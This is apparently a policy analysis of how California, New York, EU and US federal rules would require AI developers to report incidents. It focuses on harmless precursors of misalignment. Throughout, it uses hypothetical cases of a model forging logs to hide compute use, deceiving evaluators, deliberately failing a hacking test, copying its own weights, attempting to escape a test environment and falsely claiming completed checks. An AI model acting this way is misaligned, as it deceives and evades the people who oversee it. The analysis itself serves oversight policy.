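The company's lawyers could plausibly argue that the statute does not require a report, because a few hours of computing time will not kill anyone. Its safety researchers could reply that the amount hardly matters, because a model that forges one log could hide sabotage in the same way. The researchers have the better argument about what the event reveals, but if the company follows the lawyers, the state will probably never learn of the forgery.

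Small changes to the example would make it easier still to leave unreported:

| Change to the example | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| The model takes the extra time openly and leaves the log alone | Deceptive techniques |
| It forges a customer's log while working for that customer | Against the developer |
| It stays within its allowance but exaggerates how much work it finished | To subvert controls or monitoring |
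| It forges the log in a test designed to see whether it would | Outside such an evaluation |

All four versions could still be precursors of misalignment.

### The broader definitions that legislators dropped

New York's legislature originally passed a wider definition. In June 2025 it approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which required developers to report "safety incidents". According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, these included any known case of critical harm. They also included four other events, if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

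- a frontier model autonomously engaging in behaviour that no user had requested
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them
- the critical failure of a technical or administrative control
- unauthorised use of a frontier model

This definition covered autonomous behaviour even when it caused no harm. None of the changes in the table above would have ruled out a report, because the definition did not require deception or a particular victim and made no exception for tests. If a model had broken out of a closed environment without lying to anyone, the incident could have qualified both as autonomous behaviour and as a failed control.

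California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar definition of an "artificial intelligence safety incident". It also covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if that behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The part of his veto message that the Assembly committee reproduced does not mention the incident definition.

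New York's wider definition never took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators, and signed the resulting amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the 2025 text and adopted California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. Autonomous behaviour is now reportable only if it causes the required harm or meets all five conditions of the deception clause. Theft of model weights counts only if someone is hurt, and a failed control no longer counts by itself.

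New York lost less than it may seem, because the 2025 definition also required evidence of increased risk. A company could therefore have made the same argument about a few hours of computing time. The words "other than at the request of a user" would have excluded very little, since AI agents constantly take small steps that nobody specifically requested. Whether an incident had to be reported would have depended almost entirely on the developer's view of the risk. Still, the old definition was easier to meet because it had one disputed condition instead of five and did not require the increase in risk to be material.

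### How New York and Illinois differ from California

New York's usual deadline is shorter than California's, and its maximum fine for repeated violations is higher:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Start of the deadline | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
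| Deadline for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

When the reporting period starts could matter more than how long it lasts. In the example of the forged log, a Californian developer might argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until its staff finished assessing the risk. New York's wording makes that argument harder. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to consider the reporting duty while they investigate, and to document their conclusions about whether an event meets the definition. That record could help an investigator later, but the company would not have to file it.

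New York has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and its Department of Financial Services has issued guidance on filing dates. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. None of these measures settles what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means. The office that receives the reports can make rules, and from 2028 it must publish an annual report with any changes it recommends to the act.

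California's equivalent review is narrower. Each year, its Department of Technology must consider whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The statute does not require the department to review the definition of "critical safety incident".

Illinois's law, SB 315, has requirements similar to California's, including incident reporting, and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Audits could address a weakness in the other two laws, because an auditor who reviewed unreported events might question how a developer interpreted the definition of an incident. That would depend on whether auditors may see internal logs and whether their work covers decisions not to report.

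### The case for narrow definitions

A narrow definition keeps the number of reports manageable. Even a model that circumvents restrictions as rarely as Mythos Preview did could produce thousands of cases in heavy use. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's oversight office only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and such a small office could not investigate thousands of minor violations. However, a company could group similar cases into one report, so a broader duty need not require a separate report for each one.

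The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, complained that SB 53's whistleblower rules relied on subjective terms. They argued that researchers try new things and may disagree about which actions are risky. They also wanted a more flexible reporting deadline than a fixed 15 days, because a company may not know all the facts by then. Finally, they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty.

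Experience with cybersecurity supports their concern about definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a proposed federal framework, compares "critical safety incident" with the terms of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, a reportable incident still had no settled definition. But narrow definitions can be vague too, as the deception clause is, although death and injury are fairly clear triggers.

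The trade groups also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries could obtain the summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires. Incident reports raise a similar concern, since a useful report of deception might explain how a model got past its developer's monitoring, which would interest competitors and attackers. This is a good reason to protect the reports but a weaker reason to leave events out of the definition, because the state can limit who reads a report without limiting what companies must put in it.

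Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing in a letter quoted in the same analysis that without it, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. A modest law that passed could do more to counter that temptation than a stronger bill that was vetoed.

### Critics and proposed amendments

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 foundational but limited, because it makes companies disclose their intentions without requiring them to demonstrate that their safeguards work. The duty to report incidents is partly an exception because it covers events that have already happened, but mostly only those that have caused serious harm.

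Others think the laws place the duty to report on too few companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for AI agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. They add that a developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download can no longer observe most of what the model does. Hochul acknowledged a version of this problem in her signing memo, which allows a developer to describe the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated party has modified its model. The memo is reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the companies that deploy models, and would make reports less burdensome to file.

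OpenAI did not support SB 53 before it became law. On 21 August 2026, it asked California to extend the law to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI proposed that developers monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The request followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which, according to Politico, had not triggered the law.

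The current text defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a new model partway through its first training run may not yet qualify. OpenAI's proposal would remove that doubt. The word "could" would also cover some near misses, and the developer would not have to show deception or a risk of catastrophe. A duty to monitor might help developers notice more incidents.

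But the proposed wording protects third parties, and a model that forged its own developer's log would not threaten anyone else's confidential information. Whether the developer had to report the forgery would therefore still depend on the deception clause. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that circumvent internal security controls, but did not include such behaviour in its definition of a serious incident.

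Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with the bill, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. He was more critical of OpenAI's account of its earlier support for SB 53. California's legislative session was in its final days, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on implementing SB 53, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California needed to do.

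## What the European Union requires developers to report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report incidents that have led to harm, so they will rarely have to report a harmless precursor of misalignment. But developers of the most advanced models must also assess risks such as deception. Many of them have promised to send a regulator a description of the results before release and keep it up to date. Evidence that a model deceives people is more likely to reach the EU in one of these descriptions than in an incident report.

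### The definition of a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
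- serious harm to property or the environment

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses. Gomez and colleagues consider the fundamental rights category a partial exception, because someone can breach an obligation without causing visible damage. Suppose an agent strays from its task and opens a file of customers' personal records, but does nothing with them. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so the developer might have to report the intrusion even if it harmed no customer.

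But this category is hard to apply. Gomez and colleagues note that a developer would have to list every relevant obligation, decide what infringes each one, and work out how an infringement would show up in its own data. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) complains more broadly that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. In any case, a model that lies only to its own developer is unlikely to infringe anyone's fundamental rights.

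### Separate duties for models and high-risk systems

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the reporting duty that matters most for frontier developers. It applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are the most capable models, whose failures could do damage across the EU. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Article 55 sets no deadline in days.

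The EU AI Act's *Article 73* places a different duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, such as AI that forms part of a medical device. They must report to an authority in the country where the incident happened, and that authority must respond within seven days. Providers must also investigate, and until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

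The Commission, the EU's executive body, had to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the draft gives "unexpected behaviors" as an example of an incident or malfunction. The definition also requires the behaviour to lead to one of the four outcomes, so a precursor that leads to none of them does not meet it. The European Commission (2025) also states in the draft that the guidance does not cover the duty in Article 55.

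### What an incident report contains

The detailed rules for frontier developers come from a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out ten commitments, the ninth of which covers serious incidents. Companies that sign the Code agree to send an initial report containing:

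- the dates of the incident
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the material available on the model's role
- the company's response
- any action it recommends to the authorities

Until the incident is resolved, the company updates the report at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns from the company's monitoring, which may include data on near misses. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

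The deadline for the initial report depends on what happened. The Code's deadlines match those in Article 73, except that the Code adds a category for cybersecurity:

| Outcome | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
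| Other serious harm, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Usually 15 days |

Under the Code, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm.

The Code also requires signatories to monitor models for incidents after release. Suggested methods include analysing logs, providing anonymous reporting channels and reading hidden chains of thought. Signatories must also look for incidents in police reports, news stories and social media. According to the preamble, evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so the company needs to collect it beforehand.

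In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting incidents under Article 55. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, shows that the template covers the same information as the Code, so near misses again appear only as background to a serious incident. The firm also notes that the template has no field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

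### Copied weights and cyberattacks

The five-day category covers cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights. Samwald and colleagues define (self-)exfiltration as the model itself or an unauthorised actor accessing the weights or transferring them from secure storage. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would clearly meet this definition, and one that only gained access to them might too. These incidents are reportable even if nobody is hurt, whereas in California the theft of weights is reportable only if death or injury follows.

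It is less clear whether a harmless breach would count as a serious incident. The Act's definition has no category for cybersecurity, and the Code gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording. A developer could therefore read the five-day rule as a faster deadline only for breaches that cause one of the four listed outcomes. The rule would still have a purpose under this reading, because the developer would have to report a breach that seriously damaged property within five days instead of 15.

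The Code's wording gives some support to a broader reading. It lists a serious breach, alongside death and infrastructure failure, as something that a model's involvement "led to", which suggests that the drafters regarded the breach as an outcome in its own right. The preamble also calls for interpretations that help to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A cautious company would report a model that had copied its own weights, even if staff had found and deleted the copy. An attempt to copy the weights that was blocked would count as a near miss at most.

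### Training and internal use

Many precursors appear before a model is on the market, when the Act's coverage is uncertain. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that even after the amendments of July 2026, the Act's scope provision refers to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If a model deceived its developer during training, the developer could argue that the Act did not yet apply.

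The Code's commitment on serious incidents, by contrast, applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which under its preamble includes development before release. A developer might reply that the Act's definitions take priority, so an unreleased model is not a "model" under the Code, but this argument would also undermine the Code's requirement to assess a model's risks before release. The broader reading is more convincing, although it relies on a voluntary document to cover a period that the Act itself may exclude.

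A model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into an AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). This rule does not cover models used in purely internal processes, unless they are models with systemic risk. A frontier developer that used an unreleased model on its own code might therefore already have reporting duties. An American company could still object that a model used only in the United States has never been on the EU market.

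Once a model is on the EU market, the Code makes no exception for incidents during the developer's own use of it. Whenever an event occurs, it must be a serious incident to be reportable. If a model deceives its developer in training and no harm follows, the event would not be reportable even if the reporting duty applied during training.

### Near misses as a reason to reassess risk

The Code counts an event as a near miss only if it could have become a serious incident. Signatories must take near misses into account when they identify a model's risks. After a near miss, a signatory may also have to update its report on a particular model or review its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages risks across all its models.

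None of this amounts to a duty to report near misses, which would require the company to tell the AI Office about each qualifying event by a deadline, however unimportant the company considered it. Under the Code, the company first decides whether the near miss casts serious doubt on its earlier conclusions. If not, it can keep the near miss to itself. If the near miss leads to a revised framework, the AI Office receives the new version within five business days, with a changelog explaining the reasons for the changes. The Code doesn't require a separate account of the near miss.

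The Code usefully also counts near misses involving "similar" models, including models from other companies. A developer that learned of a rival's near miss might have to reconsider its own risk assessment. The Code could lead signatories to routinely run searches like the one Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure, but only if the other company disclosed its near miss.

### Reporting deception without an incident

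The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks. One is loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code names misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals as possible sources of this risk. Its definition of deception includes cases where a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms.

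A signatory has to assess loss of control even if nothing has gone wrong. It develops scenarios in which control might fail, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. It sets out its reasoning and evidence in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market.

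The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each relevant evaluation, the company provides at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, plus any transcripts that materially affected the company's view of a risk. It also attaches available reports from outside evaluators. Deception in a test designed to elicit it, which California's incident definition excludes, could therefore be central to a model report in the EU.

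These reports could contain information that a public system card omits, such as the test results that Anthropic withheld for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them. A company with similar results for a model covered by the Code would have to consider whether they helped explain the model's risks, although it might argue that unreliable results were not relevant. The Code also calls for information about changes that affect safeguards. Its example is a less readable chain of thought, a concern that the architecture of GPT-6 Astra raised.

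After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. The listed grounds include near misses and evidence that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. Deception that appears in ordinary use after the model has passed its tests could therefore require an update even if it was never close to causing harm. The Code allows a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, and the AI Office must receive it within five business days of the company's final approval.

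Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. For example, a company can skip a regular update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. This exception could leave a gap, because a newly discovered tendency to deceive may have been there from the start. The company would then have to disclose it only if the discovery materially undermined its earlier case for accepting the risk.

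### What a harmless precursor would trigger

In the earlier example, a model takes extra computing time and forges an activity log to hide it. If the model is on the EU market, the forgery is probably not a serious incident, because losing a few hours of computing time is not serious harm to property. The model's use of an employee's credentials breaches the company's security, but probably not seriously enough for the five-day category. The forgery may not even count as a near miss unless the company can explain how it might have led to one of the listed outcomes.

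The forgery could still require the company to update its model report. If the company justified releasing the model partly on the grounds that its staff check activity logs, a model that forges logs weakens that justification. The Code also requires companies to state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. If unreliable logs were one of those conditions, the company would find it hard to argue afterwards that the forgery was unimportant.

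The table shows how the Code would probably treat several events that caused no harm, assuming that the developer has signed it and that its broader reading of a cybersecurity breach is at least arguable.

| Event | Incident report | Other route to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| A model deceives its testers before release | No | Model report at release |
| A released model forges a log during internal use | Probably not | Updated model report, if the forgery materially weakens the case for accepting the risk |
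| A released model tries to copy its weights but fails | Probably not | Updated model report, on the same condition |
| A released model copies its weights and staff delete the copy | Arguably, within 5 days | Updated model report, on the same condition |
| A model deceives its developer in training and never reaches the market | No | No dedicated report |

The last case is the most serious gap, because some of the most capable models stay inside a company for months before release and some are never released. A signatory must describe in general terms how its future models may differ from its current ones, including in their tendencies. It might therefore mention a deceptive unreleased model in its report on another model, but the Code does not require a full account of what the unreleased model did.

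Even a finding that reaches the AI Office may be only a few paragraphs in a long technical document. Developers have a short deadline to file an incident report, which alerts the regulator that something has happened. With a model report, the regulator's staff may have to find the warning themselves and recognise why it matters.

### Who has signed, and what the Commission can enforce

Article 55 has been binding since 2 August 2025, but the Code remains voluntary. As of September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on incidents and model reports. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

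Companies that do not sign the Code must still obey Article 55, and the EU AI Act requires them to show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. They have not committed to meeting the five-day deadline or producing the Code's model reports. They might offer something equivalent, but the Commission would have to judge whether it was adequate.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Among other things, it can request information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the rules become enforceable after one year for new models and two years for existing ones, so models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

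The European Commission has said that it will focus on whether companies that have signed the Code follow it. This could help the AI Office detect precursors, because signatories must keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide it if the office asks. An official could use that record to question a company's decision that a deceptive model did not warrant an updated report.

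The AI Office would still need a reason to ask. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. But the brief notes that EU rules don't require an independent investigation after an incident, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. It recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

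## Definitions based on what the model did instead of the harm it caused

A reporting rule can define an incident by what the model did instead of the harm it caused. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA), and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published definitions of this kind. Four months earlier, a Republican congressman had put a similar idea into a bill. Either text could cover a model that forged a log to hide its actions, even if nobody was hurt. But the agencies' guidance is voluntary, and the bill was still at its first stage in late August.

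### Control incidents and control near-misses

The agencies' document lists ten practices, mainly for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. It calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directed federal agencies to do this in official communications. The term does not imply that the agents are more intelligent than people.

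The central definition is that of an "SI control incident". As National Law Review sets out, an event must meet three conditions:

- One or more AI agents take significant actions.
- The actions are "uninstructed".
- The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the task or to ensure human oversight.

None of the conditions mentions harm. The policies can be explicit or implicit, so an agent can cause a control incident by breaking an unwritten limit.

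A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An ordinary near miss, by contrast, is an event that could have caused harm. Suppose an agent tries to edit the log of its own actions but can't change the file. The attempt could be a control near-miss because a successful edit would have weakened human oversight, even though it would not have hurt anyone.

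The agencies contrast control incidents with cybersecurity incidents, which federal law already defines. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. The two overlap when an agent breaks into another company's system, but the agencies also give examples that involve no hacking, such as an agent moving machinery in an unauthorised way, or contacting outsiders or making a payment without permission.

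Another example is an agent that exploits a weakness created by human error. Under the federal definition, the break-ins that Anthropic first regarded as closer to an operational failure could still be control incidents, because a mistake in setting up the test does not rule that out.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. In one of OpenAI's cases, the company's long-running model was following a public benchmark's instructions when it posted its results on GitHub against its users' wishes. This would count as uninstructed because the people who wrote the benchmark were neither the model's operator nor its adversaries.

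The meaning of "significant" is less clear. National Law Review's detailed summary defines "uninstructed" but not "significant". The agencies recommend that companies score the severity of incidents, and a company could use its scores to set its own threshold for which events are significant.

### Why the definition excludes hijacked models

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. The agencies treat an agent's action caused by either one as instructed, so it does not make the event a control incident.

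The agencies want to identify agents that depart from their mandate on their own, whereas a hijacked agent is following an attacker's instructions. The remedies also differ, since a developer might respond to prompt injection by filtering what its model reads, while uninstructed actions might require changes to training. Counting both kinds of incident together would also make the reports less useful as evidence of misalignment, because a rise in incidents could just mean that attackers had become more active.

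TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. A company that loses data to an agent suffers the same loss whether or not an attacker was directing the agent. The complaint is fair for incident response guidance, but it matters less for detecting misalignment.

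A more serious difficulty is that a developer may not know at first whether an attacker caused a strange action by a model. A well-made backdoor could look just like misalignment. The developer might therefore dismiss a real precursor as an attack, or wait to share it until a long investigation had ruled out an attack.

### What the agencies ask companies to share

The agencies recommend sharing different information with different groups, as National Law Review and The Vanguard USA describe:

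| Recipient | What the company shares |
|---|---|
| Organisations whose systems the agent compromised or exploited | Notice of the incident, plus timelines and transcripts for their response teams |
| Other companies involved, such as evaluators and infrastructure providers | Lessons from the incident |
| CISA and law enforcement | Whatever existing law requires |
| NIST's and the NSA's centres for AI | Voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses |
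| The public | Details, where appropriate, as early as feasible |

The voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA would be the most useful for detecting misalignment, because the agencies ask companies to focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not just the systems it compromised. If an agent entered a database, for example, the report should explain why it did so when its task didn't require it, which an ordinary cyberattack report might leave out.

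The agencies also recommend preserving the evidence needed for such an explanation, including the model's weights, saved copies from earlier in its training, its written reasoning, and the actions that controls rejected. Rejected actions are especially useful for studying near-misses because they record what an agent would have done without the control. People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's own family should cross-check them. A cross-check by outside models would have been useful in Anthropic's search of its old logs, in which Claude reviewed the transcripts of other Claude models.

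Companies face no direct penalty for ignoring the guidance, but National Law Review expects its practices to become a benchmark for whether companies act reasonably, and its definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. This could encourage companies to follow the guidance, but could also make them reluctant to call an event a control incident.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that a new part of NIST's main guidance on incident response might cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST also plans to examine what kinds of reporting AI requires.

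### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make reporting mandatory. He described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS, which cites Reuters. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report to the Secretary of Commerce once they knew, or reasonably believed, that one of the following had occurred:

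- behaviour "expressing that the model is attempting" to evade oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or modification, gain unauthorised access, or otherwise undermine human control
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to copy its weights out without authorisation
- capabilities that could seriously assist cyberattacks or the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
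- an unprompted ability to greatly accelerate or automate AI research, if the developer believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety
- a near miss involving any of these, if it would have posed a serious risk and only circumstances unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it

The Secretary could add other categories by regulation.

The clause on evading oversight is much broader than California's deception clause. It covers open disobedience and attempts to evade oversight, and it doesn't require harm or evidence of increased risk. The near-miss clause therefore adds little coverage of most precursors, because failed attempts to escape or deceive are already reportable. It might matter when an outsider prevents the harm, as the software maintainer did by refusing malicious code in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation.

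The bill's exception for evaluations is narrower than California's. Developers need not report behaviour that arises solely in an evaluation designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production deployment and the behaviour does not indicate that it would behave similarly there. Such tests are usually meant to predict behaviour in deployment, so a developer using the exception would have to argue that its own test was a poor guide to real use. Evaluation awareness could support that argument, and Anthropic gave it as a reason for withholding some of Claude Haiku 4.5's results.

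The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders and the heads of relevant committees after receiving a report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and 30 days after receiving any other report. Developers could face penalties of up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The bill would restrict the use of developers' reports against them in court.

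The Secretary would have 180 days after the act became law to decide which models and developers it covers. The bill, H.R. 9477, went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). In late August, PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* still listed it as introduced. Moran has also sponsored a bipartisan bill with Representative Ted Lieu that would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

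### What the White House has asked of developers

President Trump set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. When Anthropic disclosed the visa applications a few days later, the task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

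At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, in charge of building a reporting system. Stan explains that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (in which users get past a model's safeguards) and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

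No binding federal process had followed by mid-November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that on 12 November Michael was still describing progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that he had also promised to publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers. The task force's 120 days will end in mid-February 2027 if they began with the October meeting.

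Companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They want the independent committee that will review compliance to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). As with Illinois's audits, the value of these audits for incident reporting would depend on access to internal logs.

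It is also unclear whether early signs of misalignment that caused no harm would count as incidents. The visa applications reached a government website, and Clayton spoke mainly about products that hack government or private websites. A developer could reasonably conclude that the task force was not asking about a model that lied to its testers in a sealed environment.

### Extending reporting to near misses and unreleased models

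In September 2026, GovAI proposed that incident reporting cover near misses, training, evaluation and internal use, which would widen both state and EU rules. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government testers and the developers' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. It also recommends better ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and rules about which data developers must preserve. Without these, a developer might be unable to reconstruct the additional events it had to report.

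Together, these changes would cover an agent that nearly escaped from a training environment and attacked another company. They might not cover a forged log, which may not count as a near miss. To cover harmless deception reliably, legislators would also need a definition based on behaviour.

Few countries have well-established ways of sharing even ordinary near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. About a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while around 40% had them for responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards.

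The World Internet Conference scored incident reporting and near-miss sharing as one indicator, so even fewer countries may cover near misses. It also defined an AI incident by its harmful consequences. A country might therefore score well without any system for reporting deception that causes no harm.

### Five findings under four sets of rules

The table compares how the rules treat five findings that cause no harm outside the company. It assumes that each set of rules covers the model and its developer, and that Congress has passed Moran's bill as introduced. The EU column includes only incident reports, although some of these findings could also appear in the reports on individual models that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

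| Finding | California | EU | Federal guidance (voluntary) | Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model lies to testers in an evaluation designed to elicit deception | No: the law excludes such evaluations | No: the lie causes none of the listed harms | Doubtful: it may defeat only pretend controls | Only if it indicates similar behaviour in deployment, or the model is already deployed |
| A model deliberately fails a test of its hacking ability | Possibly: hiding the ability could materially increase catastrophic risk | No: a false score does no serious harm by itself | Probably: the false result weakens oversight | Yes: the model deceives evaluators |
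| A model forges an activity log to hide its use of extra computing time | Disputed: the developer may deny that catastrophic risk has increased | Probably not: the lost computing time is not serious property damage | Yes, if significant: the forgery weakens oversight | Yes: the model deceives its operators |
| An agent openly tries to leave a test environment, but a control blocks it | No: it deceives and injures nobody | No: it is a near miss at most | Near-miss, if it created a foreseeable risk of escape | Usually: an attempt to circumvent safeguards is enough |
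| An agent falsely tells an employee that it has run a routine check | Probably not: it may only want to appear successful | No: the false claim causes none of the listed harms | Probably not: the claim is too minor | Arguably: the employee may count as an operator |

The deliberately failed test is the strongest case under California's law. Developers use tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is safe to release, so a model that hides that ability undermines a control directly relevant to catastrophic risk. The exceptions for evaluations in California's law and Moran's bill would not apply, because the developer designed the test to measure hacking, not to elicit deception.

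The federal guidance and the bill treat attempts such as the blocked escape differently. A company following the guidance would have to consider how close the agent came to escaping. If several other barriers stood between the agent and the internet, the company might conclude that there was no foreseeable risk of a control incident. Under the bill, the attempt alone would be enough unless the exception for evaluations applied.

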